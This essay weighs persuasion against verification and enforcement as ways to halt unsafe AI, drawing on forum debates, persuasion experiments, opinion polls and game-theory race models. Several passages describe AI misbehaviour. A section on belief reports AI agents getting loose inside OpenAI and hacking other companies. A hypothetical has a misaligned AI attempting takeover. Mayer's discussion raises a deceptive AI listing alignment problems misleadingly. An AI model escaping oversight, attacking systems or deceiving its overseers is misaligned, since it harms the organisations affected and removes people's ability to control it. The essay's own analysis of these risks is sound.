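# Persuasion alone versus persuasion backed by verification and enforcement in halting unsafe AI

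## The claim that persuasion is only a first step

Companies and governments might stop building dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) because someone persuades them to, or because they would be caught and punished if they continued. People who expect advanced AI to be dangerous disagree about how much persuasion can achieve without enforcement. Some hope that good enough arguments, perhaps made by AI systems themselves, would convince every developer to hold back. Others answer that people who have been persuaded can change their minds again, and that a convinced government still has to worry about its rivals. They think restraint will last only if it is backed by monitoring and penalties, which makes persuasion at most a first step.

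Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at it. AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users legitimately intend, including when nobody is watching, and misaligned if it does not. The fear behind the debate is that a capable enough misaligned system would kill or permanently disempower humanity. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. A pivotal act is a single action, usually by one group with powerful AI, that ends this period. A pivotal process ends it through a series of steps by many actors.

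Persuasion here means changing what people believe or want through argument, evidence or demonstration, while leaving the choice with them. Verification means gathering evidence that a party is keeping its commitment, using methods the other parties accept. Enforcement means stopping or penalizing violations. Each can exist without the others. An inspector who may count the chips in a data centre but not switch them off provides verification without enforcement. A country that refuses to sell advanced chips to a rival is enforcing a limit that the rival never accepted.

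In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) similarly distinguishes "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is, from "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Good arguments can greatly improve risk evaluation, but whether they also provide capability restraint is disputed.

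### How the debate began

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if all the powerful actors held back together, he argued, they would only postpone the danger unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

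Yudkowsky concluded that the first group to build an AI it can control must use it to stop everyone else. His usual example was an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, which he did not recommend but offered as a slight overestimate of the power required. He also held that no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop everyone else. To ridicule the idea, he described an AI that only persuades, a language model released on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything. He wrote that this "will be cool", and that some other laboratory will destroy the world six months later anyway.

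Andrew Critch, also an AI researcher, argued against plans of this kind in two posts the same year. The earlier post, published before "AGI Ruin", described what happens when a laboratory intends to shut down its competitors by force. Other laboratories learn of the plan, become afraid, and cut corners to build AGI first. The laboratory also has to hire people who are comfortable with invading other people's property, and they may not trust one another for long. Critch thought the reasoning behind the plan was flawed too. Even if some other project would eventually build unsafe AGI unless the world prevented it, the laboratory need not be the one to prevent it. He argued that well before AGI, a company will have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and those outsiders can then help to regulate. One reader objected to this case for persuasion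 by demonstration, citing gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The reader pointed out that the world had seen frightening demonstrations in that field and had plenty of regulatory ideas, but still had not banned the research.

Critch's later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), responded directly to "AGI Ruin". He accepted that nothing passively safe is strong enough to stop all other AGI projects, and took this as a reason for no single actor to try. He illustrated the alternative with an "AI immune system", made up of a far more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would physically disable any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if various states and companies each designed, built and installed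 their own part. Critch considered the process safer because the change comes piecemeal, and easier because nobody has to fear a sudden seizure of control, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied underneath by asking who runs the emitters, how they monitor every computer in the world, and what violence awaits a country that refuses to submit its computers for monitoring. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any such arrangement would be. His questions are apt because Critch's proposal also involves force. In the earlier post, Critch had already endorsed developing hardware-destroying tools for emergencies and objected only to AGI companies planning them. Both men expected someone to hold the means of physically stopping a dangerous project, but they differed over who that would be and how the world would get there.

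Part of the disagreement is also about what "pivotal act" means. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, pointed out that a powerful global institution that effectively regulates AI would be a pivotal act, since the definition depends only on the result. Other forum participants made the same point about an ordinary moratorium that works. A commenter under Mayer's post added that melting the GPUs once would not count, because people would build more. The system would have to keep melting them and survive attempts to stop it, either because governments had agreed to the plan or because the system was very hard to stop. Once "pivotal act" covers treaties, treaties and pivotal acts are no longer alternatives, and the remaining disagreement is about what could make a prohibition hold.

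Two commenters on So8res (2022), *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, a post by Yudkowsky's collaborator Nate Soares under his forum name, disagreed about whether persuasion followed by enforcement could work. One, aogara, proposed solving the technical problems, convincing influential people in machine learning and policy that developers must adopt the solutions, and then making adoption general by monitoring large projects and controlling compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run AI). Convincing the heads of Google and Facebook would be difficult, aogara thought, but not impossible. Rob Bensinger was much less hopeful. He considered an act that merely delays doom a failure, and wrote that a lasting worldwide ban on GPUs outside one central project, with pervasive monitoring and enforcement, "seems impossible to me". He thought modest coordination might give researchers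 some more time, but hoped instead to use early AGI, or some other new technology, to stop AGI from spreading.

The two positions rest on different expectations about the future. Bensinger expected that a person with a mass-market computer would eventually be able to train an AGI that destroys the world. aogara expected governments and corporations to keep a sizable lead over individuals, so that they could contain a home-made AGI after the fact by denying it resources and exposing its plans. Monitoring a limited number of large projects may be enough if aogara is right, but it would have to extend to every home if Bensinger is.

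### Three versions of the claim

"Persuasion is only a first step" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

In the strong version, persuasion can never end the acute risk period, whatever institutions it produces. Convinced leaders can gain time, but something else has to end the period, such as a powerful AI that stops the remaining projects. Bensinger's position comes close to this. "AGI Ruin" is usually read the same way, but Yudkowsky made an exception for a complete worldwide halt in hardware and software progress. Strictly, then, he accepted that an agreement could work but did not believe that anyone would make one.

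The moderate version holds that persuasion can end the risk, but only if institutions make the result last. Laws, inspections and controls on chips have to outlast the mood and the leaders that produced them. This is aogara's sequence, and most proposals for an AI treaty presuppose it. A restraint that held for decades without inspection, despite incentives to break it, would count against the need for such institutions. If no feasible institution could make the result last, the moderate version would have the same practical implications as the strong one.

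According to the weak version, lock-in makes success more likely. Few people would deny this, but it would be true even if unverified promises nearly always held and inspection added only a few points of probability at great expense. Anyone who accepts only the weak version still has to ask how much money monitoring would require, how much liberty it would take away, and how much safety it would add. A broken corporate pledge supports the weak version, but does not by itself show that no pledge could have held.

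### Could agreement be enough?

The opposing view is that agreement needs no policing if it is deep and widespread enough. Mayer illustrated this with a thought experiment. He imagines an article so easy to understand, and so likely to spread, that everyone who read it would understand alignment well enough to make building a misaligned AGI by accident practically impossible. Publishing it would be a pivotal act that required only an internet connection and created no central authority. In Mayer's account, control over AI would still exist, but it would come from what all the readers understood.

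When questioned in the comments, Mayer spelled out the conditions. The article's contents must reach everyone who might otherwise build a misaligned AGI by accident, now or in the future, and none of those people may want to build one on purpose. If some did, Mayer thought the article might still work by creating enough pressure for effective regulation. That second path is the moderate version again. The first depends on the article teaching people how to avoid a mistake, which is easier to ask of them than giving up an advantage. But a developer who fully understands the danger and has no safe method still has to choose whether to stop.

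Another commenter argued that one can achieve a pivotal act "simply by durably changing a great many people's minds". The commenter's example, explicitly not a recommendation, was a misaligned AI that tries to take over the world and narrowly fails, killing tens of thousands to millions of people. In the backlash, every major power bans further AI development and is willing to use military force against any state that defects. Because the example includes enforcement, it cannot show that changing minds is enough. Mayer also doubted that such a disaster would persuade governments to ban AI development, and put the chance at well under 50%, probably under 10%. Governments would probably try to build their own AGI instead, thinking that others were rushing and that they could do better. Yudkowsky had voiced a similar worry in 2021 that officials might channel public fear into a national project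 to build AGI first. These are guesses about political psychology, but they identify a way that persuasion could convince people of the danger and still make matters worse.

Mayer preferred a different idea, an AI that explains why alignment is hard. Conceptual arguments had not stopped anyone, but rigorous mathematics, or experiments that reliably produce the feared behaviour, might. Frequent false alarms would also be tolerable. If half the dangers the AI reported turned out to be harmless, people would have been too careful, whereas an AI that wrongly certifies a design as safe could get everyone killed. Mayer also warned that an AI able to do this might already be dangerous, that its explanations might help developers build stronger systems, and that a deceptive one could list problems that, once solved, would still leave the next AI misaligned.

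### From belief to lasting restraint

Getting from a convincing argument to the end of the acute risk period takes five steps: belief, commitment, detection, penalty and durability. The moderate version of the claim requires all five, while the view that agreement is enough requires only belief and commitment, plus some reason why they last.

Persuasion has to reach the people who can stop a training run, and it has to convince them of a danger that warrants stopping it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64% of Americans said AI development was too fast and 8% said it was too slow. Some of people's reasons for wanting a slowdown, such as data centres' electricity use and lost jobs, would not necessarily lead them to support a halt to AGI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and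 Sabien, 2026) looks back on the first year of the bestselling book of the same name, which was praised by people as different as Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. It reports that during the same year AI agents got loose inside OpenAI and by July were hacking other companies. Better evidence that persuasion affects decisions would be decision-makers who changed course because of an argument and kept to the new course after hearing the counter-arguments. Leaders who accepted the danger and still sped up would be evidence against it.

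Next, belief has to turn into a commitment, and rivals may hesitate to go first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one leading company stops its capability research on its own terms, without a prior agreement, and resumes training if the others do not follow. If a company tried this and its competitors also stopped without inspections, that would be the strongest evidence so far for relying on persuasion alone. If the company resumed training within months, the case for binding agreements would be stronger.

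Governments have begun to make statements. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, at a summit that Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, describes as producing no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). World leaders at the United Nations also called for the race to be reined in. Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed these calls but said the situation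 requires practical solutions. All of these statements belong to the commitment link, and some only promise further talks.

Verification is meant to detect cheating. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes its purpose as letting countries pursue shared commitments with greater confidence that others are upholding them. That confidence matters even between honest parties, because a state that intends to keep its word may still break it for fear that the other side already has. Verification is adequate if inspectors, human or AI, would notice cheating before the cheater reached the forbidden capability. Commitments that survived for long periods without inspection would suggest that verification is unnecessary, but only where a party had the means to cheat and could have gained by it.

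Yudkowsky's question about the country that refuses monitoring concerns penalties. Violators who backed down once exposed would be evidence that detection matters by itself, while violators who carried on after exposure and stopped when penalized would be evidence that penalties matter. Neither view would be supported if the only penalties strong enough to work are ones that no government would dare to impose, which may be the case.

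How durable the restraint must be depends on whether it is meant to end. Some participants in the forum debates want a moratorium only until researchers know how to build AGI safely, which might take decades. Others want a permanent prohibition. One participant objected that a regime able to guarantee this would have to be more stable than any state in history and would need surveillance powers that a later ruler could turn on dissidents. Past agreements can show whether restraint tends to survive a change of government or the discovery of a cheaper route to the forbidden technology. They offer less guidance on a ban that must never fail, which Yudkowsky's argument requires if a single unsafe AGI is enough to kill everyone.

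## What persuasion changes and how long it lasts

AI systems can now change people's stated opinions in written conversations more effectively than trained human persuaders can. But most of the change fades within a year, and people who change their minds do not reliably change what they do. The experiments mostly covered subjects such as housing policy, basic income or conspiracy theories, and most participants were members of the public paid to take part. Applying the results to a halt in AI development means extrapolating from low-stakes opinions to decisions worth billions of dollars.

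### From argument to belief

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved opinion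 by 6.9 points, and the AI systems moved it by 5.9 points more.

The AI systems' advantage came largely from the volume of text they produced. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An AI would therefore probably have the same advantage whether it argued that the danger from AI was real or exaggerated.

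These participants had agreed to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. Its 3,160 participants, all American voters, used a chatbot built for the study for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a more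 sensitive three-question index detected a small effect.

Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings for it. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained discussion. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Besides being dishonest, covert persuasion through everyday chatbots therefore looks like a poor way to build support for restraint.

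People who expect to hear only one side can be harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 participants a short warning that someone can instruct an AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in political attitudes by about half. In experiments on conspiracy beliefs, however, *Just the Facts* (2026) found no detectable loss of persuasive effect when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. The results may differ because the first warning suggested bias, or because conspiracy beliefs depend more on facts that an AI can supply. A head of government hearing about AI risk would certainly hear accusations of bias, along with a counter-argument from companies that want to continue development.

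The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the nearest evidence on how persuasion affects informed people who are used to defending their views. The Forecasting Research Institute organized it to produce agreed estimates of global dangers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the institute brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and offered prizes for accuracy. The two groups still had not converged after long discussion. The tournament did not test the effect of any single argument, but it gives reason not to assume that experts would change their views as much as survey participants do.

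### How long a changed opinion lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in total. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month. When contacted again in September 2026, 2,782 participants in the study comparing AI with debaters and canvassers rated the same policies, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

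The remaining evidence is thinner. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented social media favourably kept about 60% of its effect after three weeks. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports conversations with people who held conspiracy theories about recent attacks on Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk. One to two months later, those participants also believed less in other conspiracy theories in some analyses but not in others. The studies used different subjects and scales, so they do not give a single rate of decay, but they are consistent with most of the effect disappearing within months and a little remaining.

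Most of these participants heard the case once and then returned to their usual sources of information. Repeating the case might preserve the effect, but researchers have yet to test this properly, and opponents can repeat their case too. How long the effect lasts matters for the argument over lock-in, because an opinion that lasts a few months can still help win a vote or get a treaty signed. It is less likely to keep a restraint in place for decades, unless the law or treaty is hard to reverse.

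### When the method is exposed

Manipulation through false claims, misleading selection of facts or concealment can at first change beliefs as much as persuasion by true arguments, which gives people reasons they can check. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed then argued for or against it. In this first experiment, with 1,092 people, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

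The researchers then told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. These corrections came immediately and addressed each false claim, which real corrections seldom do, so a deceptive campaign might work for longer outside the experiment. But if a government restrains its AI industry because of a staged or exaggerated demonstration, every opponent of the policy has a motive to expose the demonstration, and the exposure could discredit the sound arguments as well.

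Honesty did little to weaken the AI's case against conspiracy theories in these experiments. When an ordinary version of GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, the increase in conspiracy belief when it argued for the theories shrank to 4.6 points, while the decrease when it argued against them stayed at about 11. But in the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the prompting and training methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. A campaign that judged its AI only by how many minds it changed would therefore tend to drift into manipulation, even if nobody chose to manipulate people.

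### From belief to action

People may also change their opinions without acting on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But how much a model or strategy changed opinions was almost uncorrelated with how much it increased signing. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures.

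Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not already supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. If the same holds for AI policy, explaining the danger to sceptics and getting worried people to act are separate tasks, and success at the first is little evidence of success at the second.

Persuasion's effect on what people do can also fade. In the last of the experiments with professional persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a canvasser. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

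A signature or £1 is a small sacrifice, and none of these experiments included a head of state whom rivals would accuse of surrendering a technological lead, or an executive whose fortune depends on the next model. Such people have stronger motives to resist, and advisers who will rebut the argument after the persuader has left. They also have more time and better information, and changing the mind of one of them could matter more than changing thousands of votes. The experiments don't show which of these considerations is more important.

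Some evidence suggests that people can believe AI is dangerous and build it anyway. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. She also observed that many people from the AI safety community had gone on to develop more capable AI, some as heads of companies. Grace found this encouraging, since such people need help to act on a belief they already hold. It is equally a reason to doubt that belief alone will stop them.

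### From public opinion to policy

Most of the US public already wants slower AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

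Federal policy had not followed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that President Trump opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage, even though leaders of the AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Fewer than half of the adults polled considered competition with China a high priority for AI policy, and two thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

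Voters had no obvious way to turn this discontent into a change of policy. Only 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party would do a good job. People's preference for slower development also does not show what they would give up for it. Most respondents wanted the government to give high priority to economic growth, and the published results do not show how many would change their vote over AI. Since a majority already agrees with it, a campaign for restraint would probably gain more from persuading people to base their vote on AI, and from having a convincing answer about China, than from persuading more people that AI is moving too fast.

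### Why a persuaded government can change course

A halt that a government adopts because it was persuaded may not last. An election can replace that government with one that was never persuaded, and a decision that rests on a leader's personal conviction may not survive that leader's departure. Lobbying can also weaken the halt, because a few companies and investors would lose a great deal from it and have good reason to fight it every year, while the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is invisible and spread across everyone.

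New evidence can undo a commitment without anyone acting in bad faith. If several years pass without a disaster, the original warnings may look exaggerated, even if the halt prevented one. A promising result in alignment research might persuade officials that the danger has passed before it has. The reward for resuming may also grow as rivals stop, because a lead is then easier to win.

Germany's policy on nuclear power shows that such decisions can be reversed quickly and in either direction. A centre-left government legislated a phase-out in 2002. Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed the extension a few months later, after the Fukushima accident. The last reactors closed in 2023. Grace counts this kind of volatility as a reason for hope about AI. She argues that even a one-year delay gives the public and foreign governments time to be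 persuaded, and that they may then extend it. That is plausible when the evidence of danger is mounting, but a delay also gives a persuaded government time to change its mind.

### The best case for persuasion alone

Grace argues that people often coordinate without a treaty or anyone to enforce it. Her simplest example is that the whole world avoids eating sand. Nobody has to monitor this, because eating sand harms the person who does it and nearly everyone knows that. If building advanced AI is also bad for whoever builds it, then spreading accurate information might be enough to stop everyone except irrational people and those with unusual values.

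Whether persuasion removes the incentive to build AI depends on how dangerous people believe AI to be. Grace illustrates this with a simple game in which a player who builds AI alone can take everything the other has, provided the AI does not destroy them both. If destruction is certain, neither player has any reason to build, whatever the other does. With the payoffs she chose and a 50% chance of destruction, each player does best by copying the other. If the chance is very low, building is always the better choice and the players are in an ordinary arms race. Grace made up the payoffs, so the game does not show where the real thresholds lie, but it shows that convincing people of *some* risk may leave their incentive to build intact. This matters because the median researcher in her survey put the risk at 5–10%.

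Persuasion need not reach everyone. Grace points out that people who like Victorian clothes still don't wear them in the street, because it would seem odd. She suggests that a similar norm against dangerous AI research could restrain people who had never studied the arguments. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she says she has little evidence for this.

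Societies have slowed or abandoned some valuable technologies, which is strong evidence that such technologies are not inevitable. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have largely refrained from cloning people or altering their genes, without explicitly agreeing to.

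The examples are weaker evidence for persuasion without enforcement. No international inspectors were involved, but the Food and Drug Administration has legal powers, and China imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of babies there. Early research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is a closer example of persuasion alone, since the researchers organized a moratorium on their own work. They then replaced the moratorium with lasting guidelines that prohibited certain experiments but allowed the research to continue. Grace also mentions that physicists around Leo Szilárd delayed publishing nuclear research in the 1940s so that it would not help Germany. Their restraint was voluntary, but it was meant to hold back an enemy, and the United States went on to build the bomb.

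Persuading people not to build AI is also harder than persuading them not to eat sand, because sand is unpleasant from the first mouthful, while each more capable AI system may earn its developer money and prestige until one causes a catastrophe. Grace acknowledges that decision-makers may gain from building dangerous AI if the harm comes much later. Persuasion alone would be most likely to work if developers became convinced that the very next system would probably kill them too.

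## Why rivals who agree about the danger may still race

Persuasion might convince two rival governments that advanced AI could kill everyone, and even get them to agree on how likely that is. They could still race, because each has to consider what would happen if it stopped and the other did not. In Grace's simple game, the players' incentive to build AI depended on how likely the AI was to destroy them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can also help show how much rivals would need to trust each other and what inspections and penalties would add.

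### Two states and one choice

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Two equally capable states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to build AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If a state builds AGI safely, it gains 100 and its rival loses 100. In a catastrophe, each loses 900. If only one state builds, the chance of catastrophe is p. If both build, they race and take less care over safety, so the chance of catastrophe rises to p plus 5 percentage points, and each is equally likely to win.

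A state that builds alone has an expected score of 100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p, or 100 − 1,000p. Similar calculations give its other expected scores.

| What happens | Formula | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 100 − 1,000p | 50 | −100 | −500 |
| Both race | −45 − 900p | −90 | −225 | −585 |
| It holds back, the rival builds | −100 − 800p | −140 | −260 | −580 |

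If the rival holds back, a state gains more from building than the 0 it would get from mutual restraint only when p is below 10%. If the rival is building anyway and the AI turns out safe, joining the race gives the state an even chance of winning instead of a certain loss of 100. Joining also raises the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which lowers the state's expected payoff by 45. Joining is therefore better as long as 100 × (1 − p) is more than 45, which means p is below 55%.

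When the risk is below 10%, each state does best to build whether or not the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that both put the risk at 5% will race, and each can expect to lose 90.

From 10% to 55%, each state wants to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

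Above 55%, holding back is better whatever the rival does, so persuasion alone is enough.

In the middle range, a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. With p written as a fraction, it should hold back if that likelihood is at least (55 − 100p) ÷ (900p − 45). This threshold is about 68% when p is 12% and 26% when p is 20%. Convincing both governments that the danger is greater can therefore help even when it does not guarantee restraint, because each then needs less confidence in the other. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only for a state confident enough that its rival is also constrained.

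### Which game the AI race resembles

Researchers disagree about which of these games describes the real race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a positive "rivalry coefficient". Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a state that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure. The formula contains no term for catastrophe, because the paper assumes that states care more about immediate defeat than about future misalignment. Its conclusion therefore applies more to leaders who have not taken the danger seriously than to those who have.

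In other models, which include the catastrophe, the race usually becomes an assurance game once the catastrophe is bad enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach this conclusion for a race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rank mutual restraint first, racing alone second, a mutual race third and holding back alone last. The scores in the illustration follow the same order between 10% and 55%. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that states tend to accelerate while the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but the states may still race.

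Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the illustration, this holds when the risk is 10% or higher, but if the risk is below 55%, a state that expects its rival to build would still do better to build too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published model to the illustration. It assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and it varies how bad the catastrophe is. For two evenly matched states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, the formulas produce a race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance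 game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above that, both pause regardless. More uncertainty about the technology lowers both thresholds, because neither state can be confident of winning a race. The model favors pausing in one respect, since it assumes that a state that pauses can still build superintelligence later with no risk, and researchers may not find a method that safe.

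### How much a race adds to the danger

Whether persuasion alone can work depends heavily on the 5 extra points of risk from racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states deciding when to deploy AGI in a race that is already under way. The first to deploy takes most or all of the prize, but both suffer equally if the AI is misaligned. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same for the leader and the follower, and it cancels out when a state compares the two positions. In the model, a state deploys once the prize is worth more than I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], a threshold that does not include the severity of the catastrophe. Here I is the cost of building, S is the follower's share of the prize and π is the chance that the AI is safe.

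Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. Under deterrence, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, but a state that stays out of the AGI race can still be destroyed by its rival's mistake.

The illustration gives Tan's result if racing adds nothing to the risk. Even at p = 60%, a state whose rival is building would then score −540 by joining and −580 by staying out. If racing does add 5 percentage points to the risk, a worse catastrophe instead favors holding back. If the catastrophe scored −2,000 instead of −900, those 5 points alone would lower a state's score by 100, and holding back would be better whatever the rival did at any p above about 5%. A government told that its rival's AI might kill everyone therefore has no reason to stay out of the race unless it also believes that its own entry would make the catastrophe noticeably more likely. Tan's states also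 take each other's racing as given, so the model does not show that an agreement made before the race would fail.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman explain why racing might add to the risk. In their model, competing teams differ in skill, and each chooses how careful to be. A team's score is its skill minus its level of precaution. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the less careful that team was, the more likely a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds another team succeeding, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

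Suppose two teams are racing, neither knows its own skill or the other's, and dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible difference in skill. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give a 50% chance of disaster if enmity is 1, and zero risk if enmity is one half, because both teams then take full precautions.

More information generally makes the race more dangerous. At the highest enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's skill, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. In the two-state illustration, losing to a safe rival is much less bad than catastrophe, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.2. At that level, teams with no information would take full precautions, but fully informed teams would still run about a 19% risk of disaster. These teams are already racing, and they learn how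 close their competitors are. An inspector's report that a rival has stopped would have a different effect, though inspectors who can confirm that may also learn how quickly the rival could start again.

### Why a deal that both sides want may fail

States could also make losing less harmful by agreeing to share the benefits of AGI, which Tan proposes doing through a treaty. In the illustration, halving both the winner's gain and the loser's loss lowers the point at which persuasion alone is enough from 55% to 10%. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, losing may already be less harmful than the race models assume. In the same collection, Karl Mueller notes that leaders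 act on what they believe about AGI, so an exaggerated fear of losing could still drive a race.

The winner may be strong enough to break a promise to share the prize. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) addresses the general problem. War destroys things both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. If two states dispute land worth 100, have equal chances of winning and would each lose 20 by fighting, each can expect 30 from war. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30.

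Fearon argues that rational states may still fail to reach such a settlement for two main reasons. They have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, in which at least one of them cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later. A state that expects to become much stronger can promise moderation, but its rival knows that the stronger state will later be able to demand more and have reason to do so. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both reasons to superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

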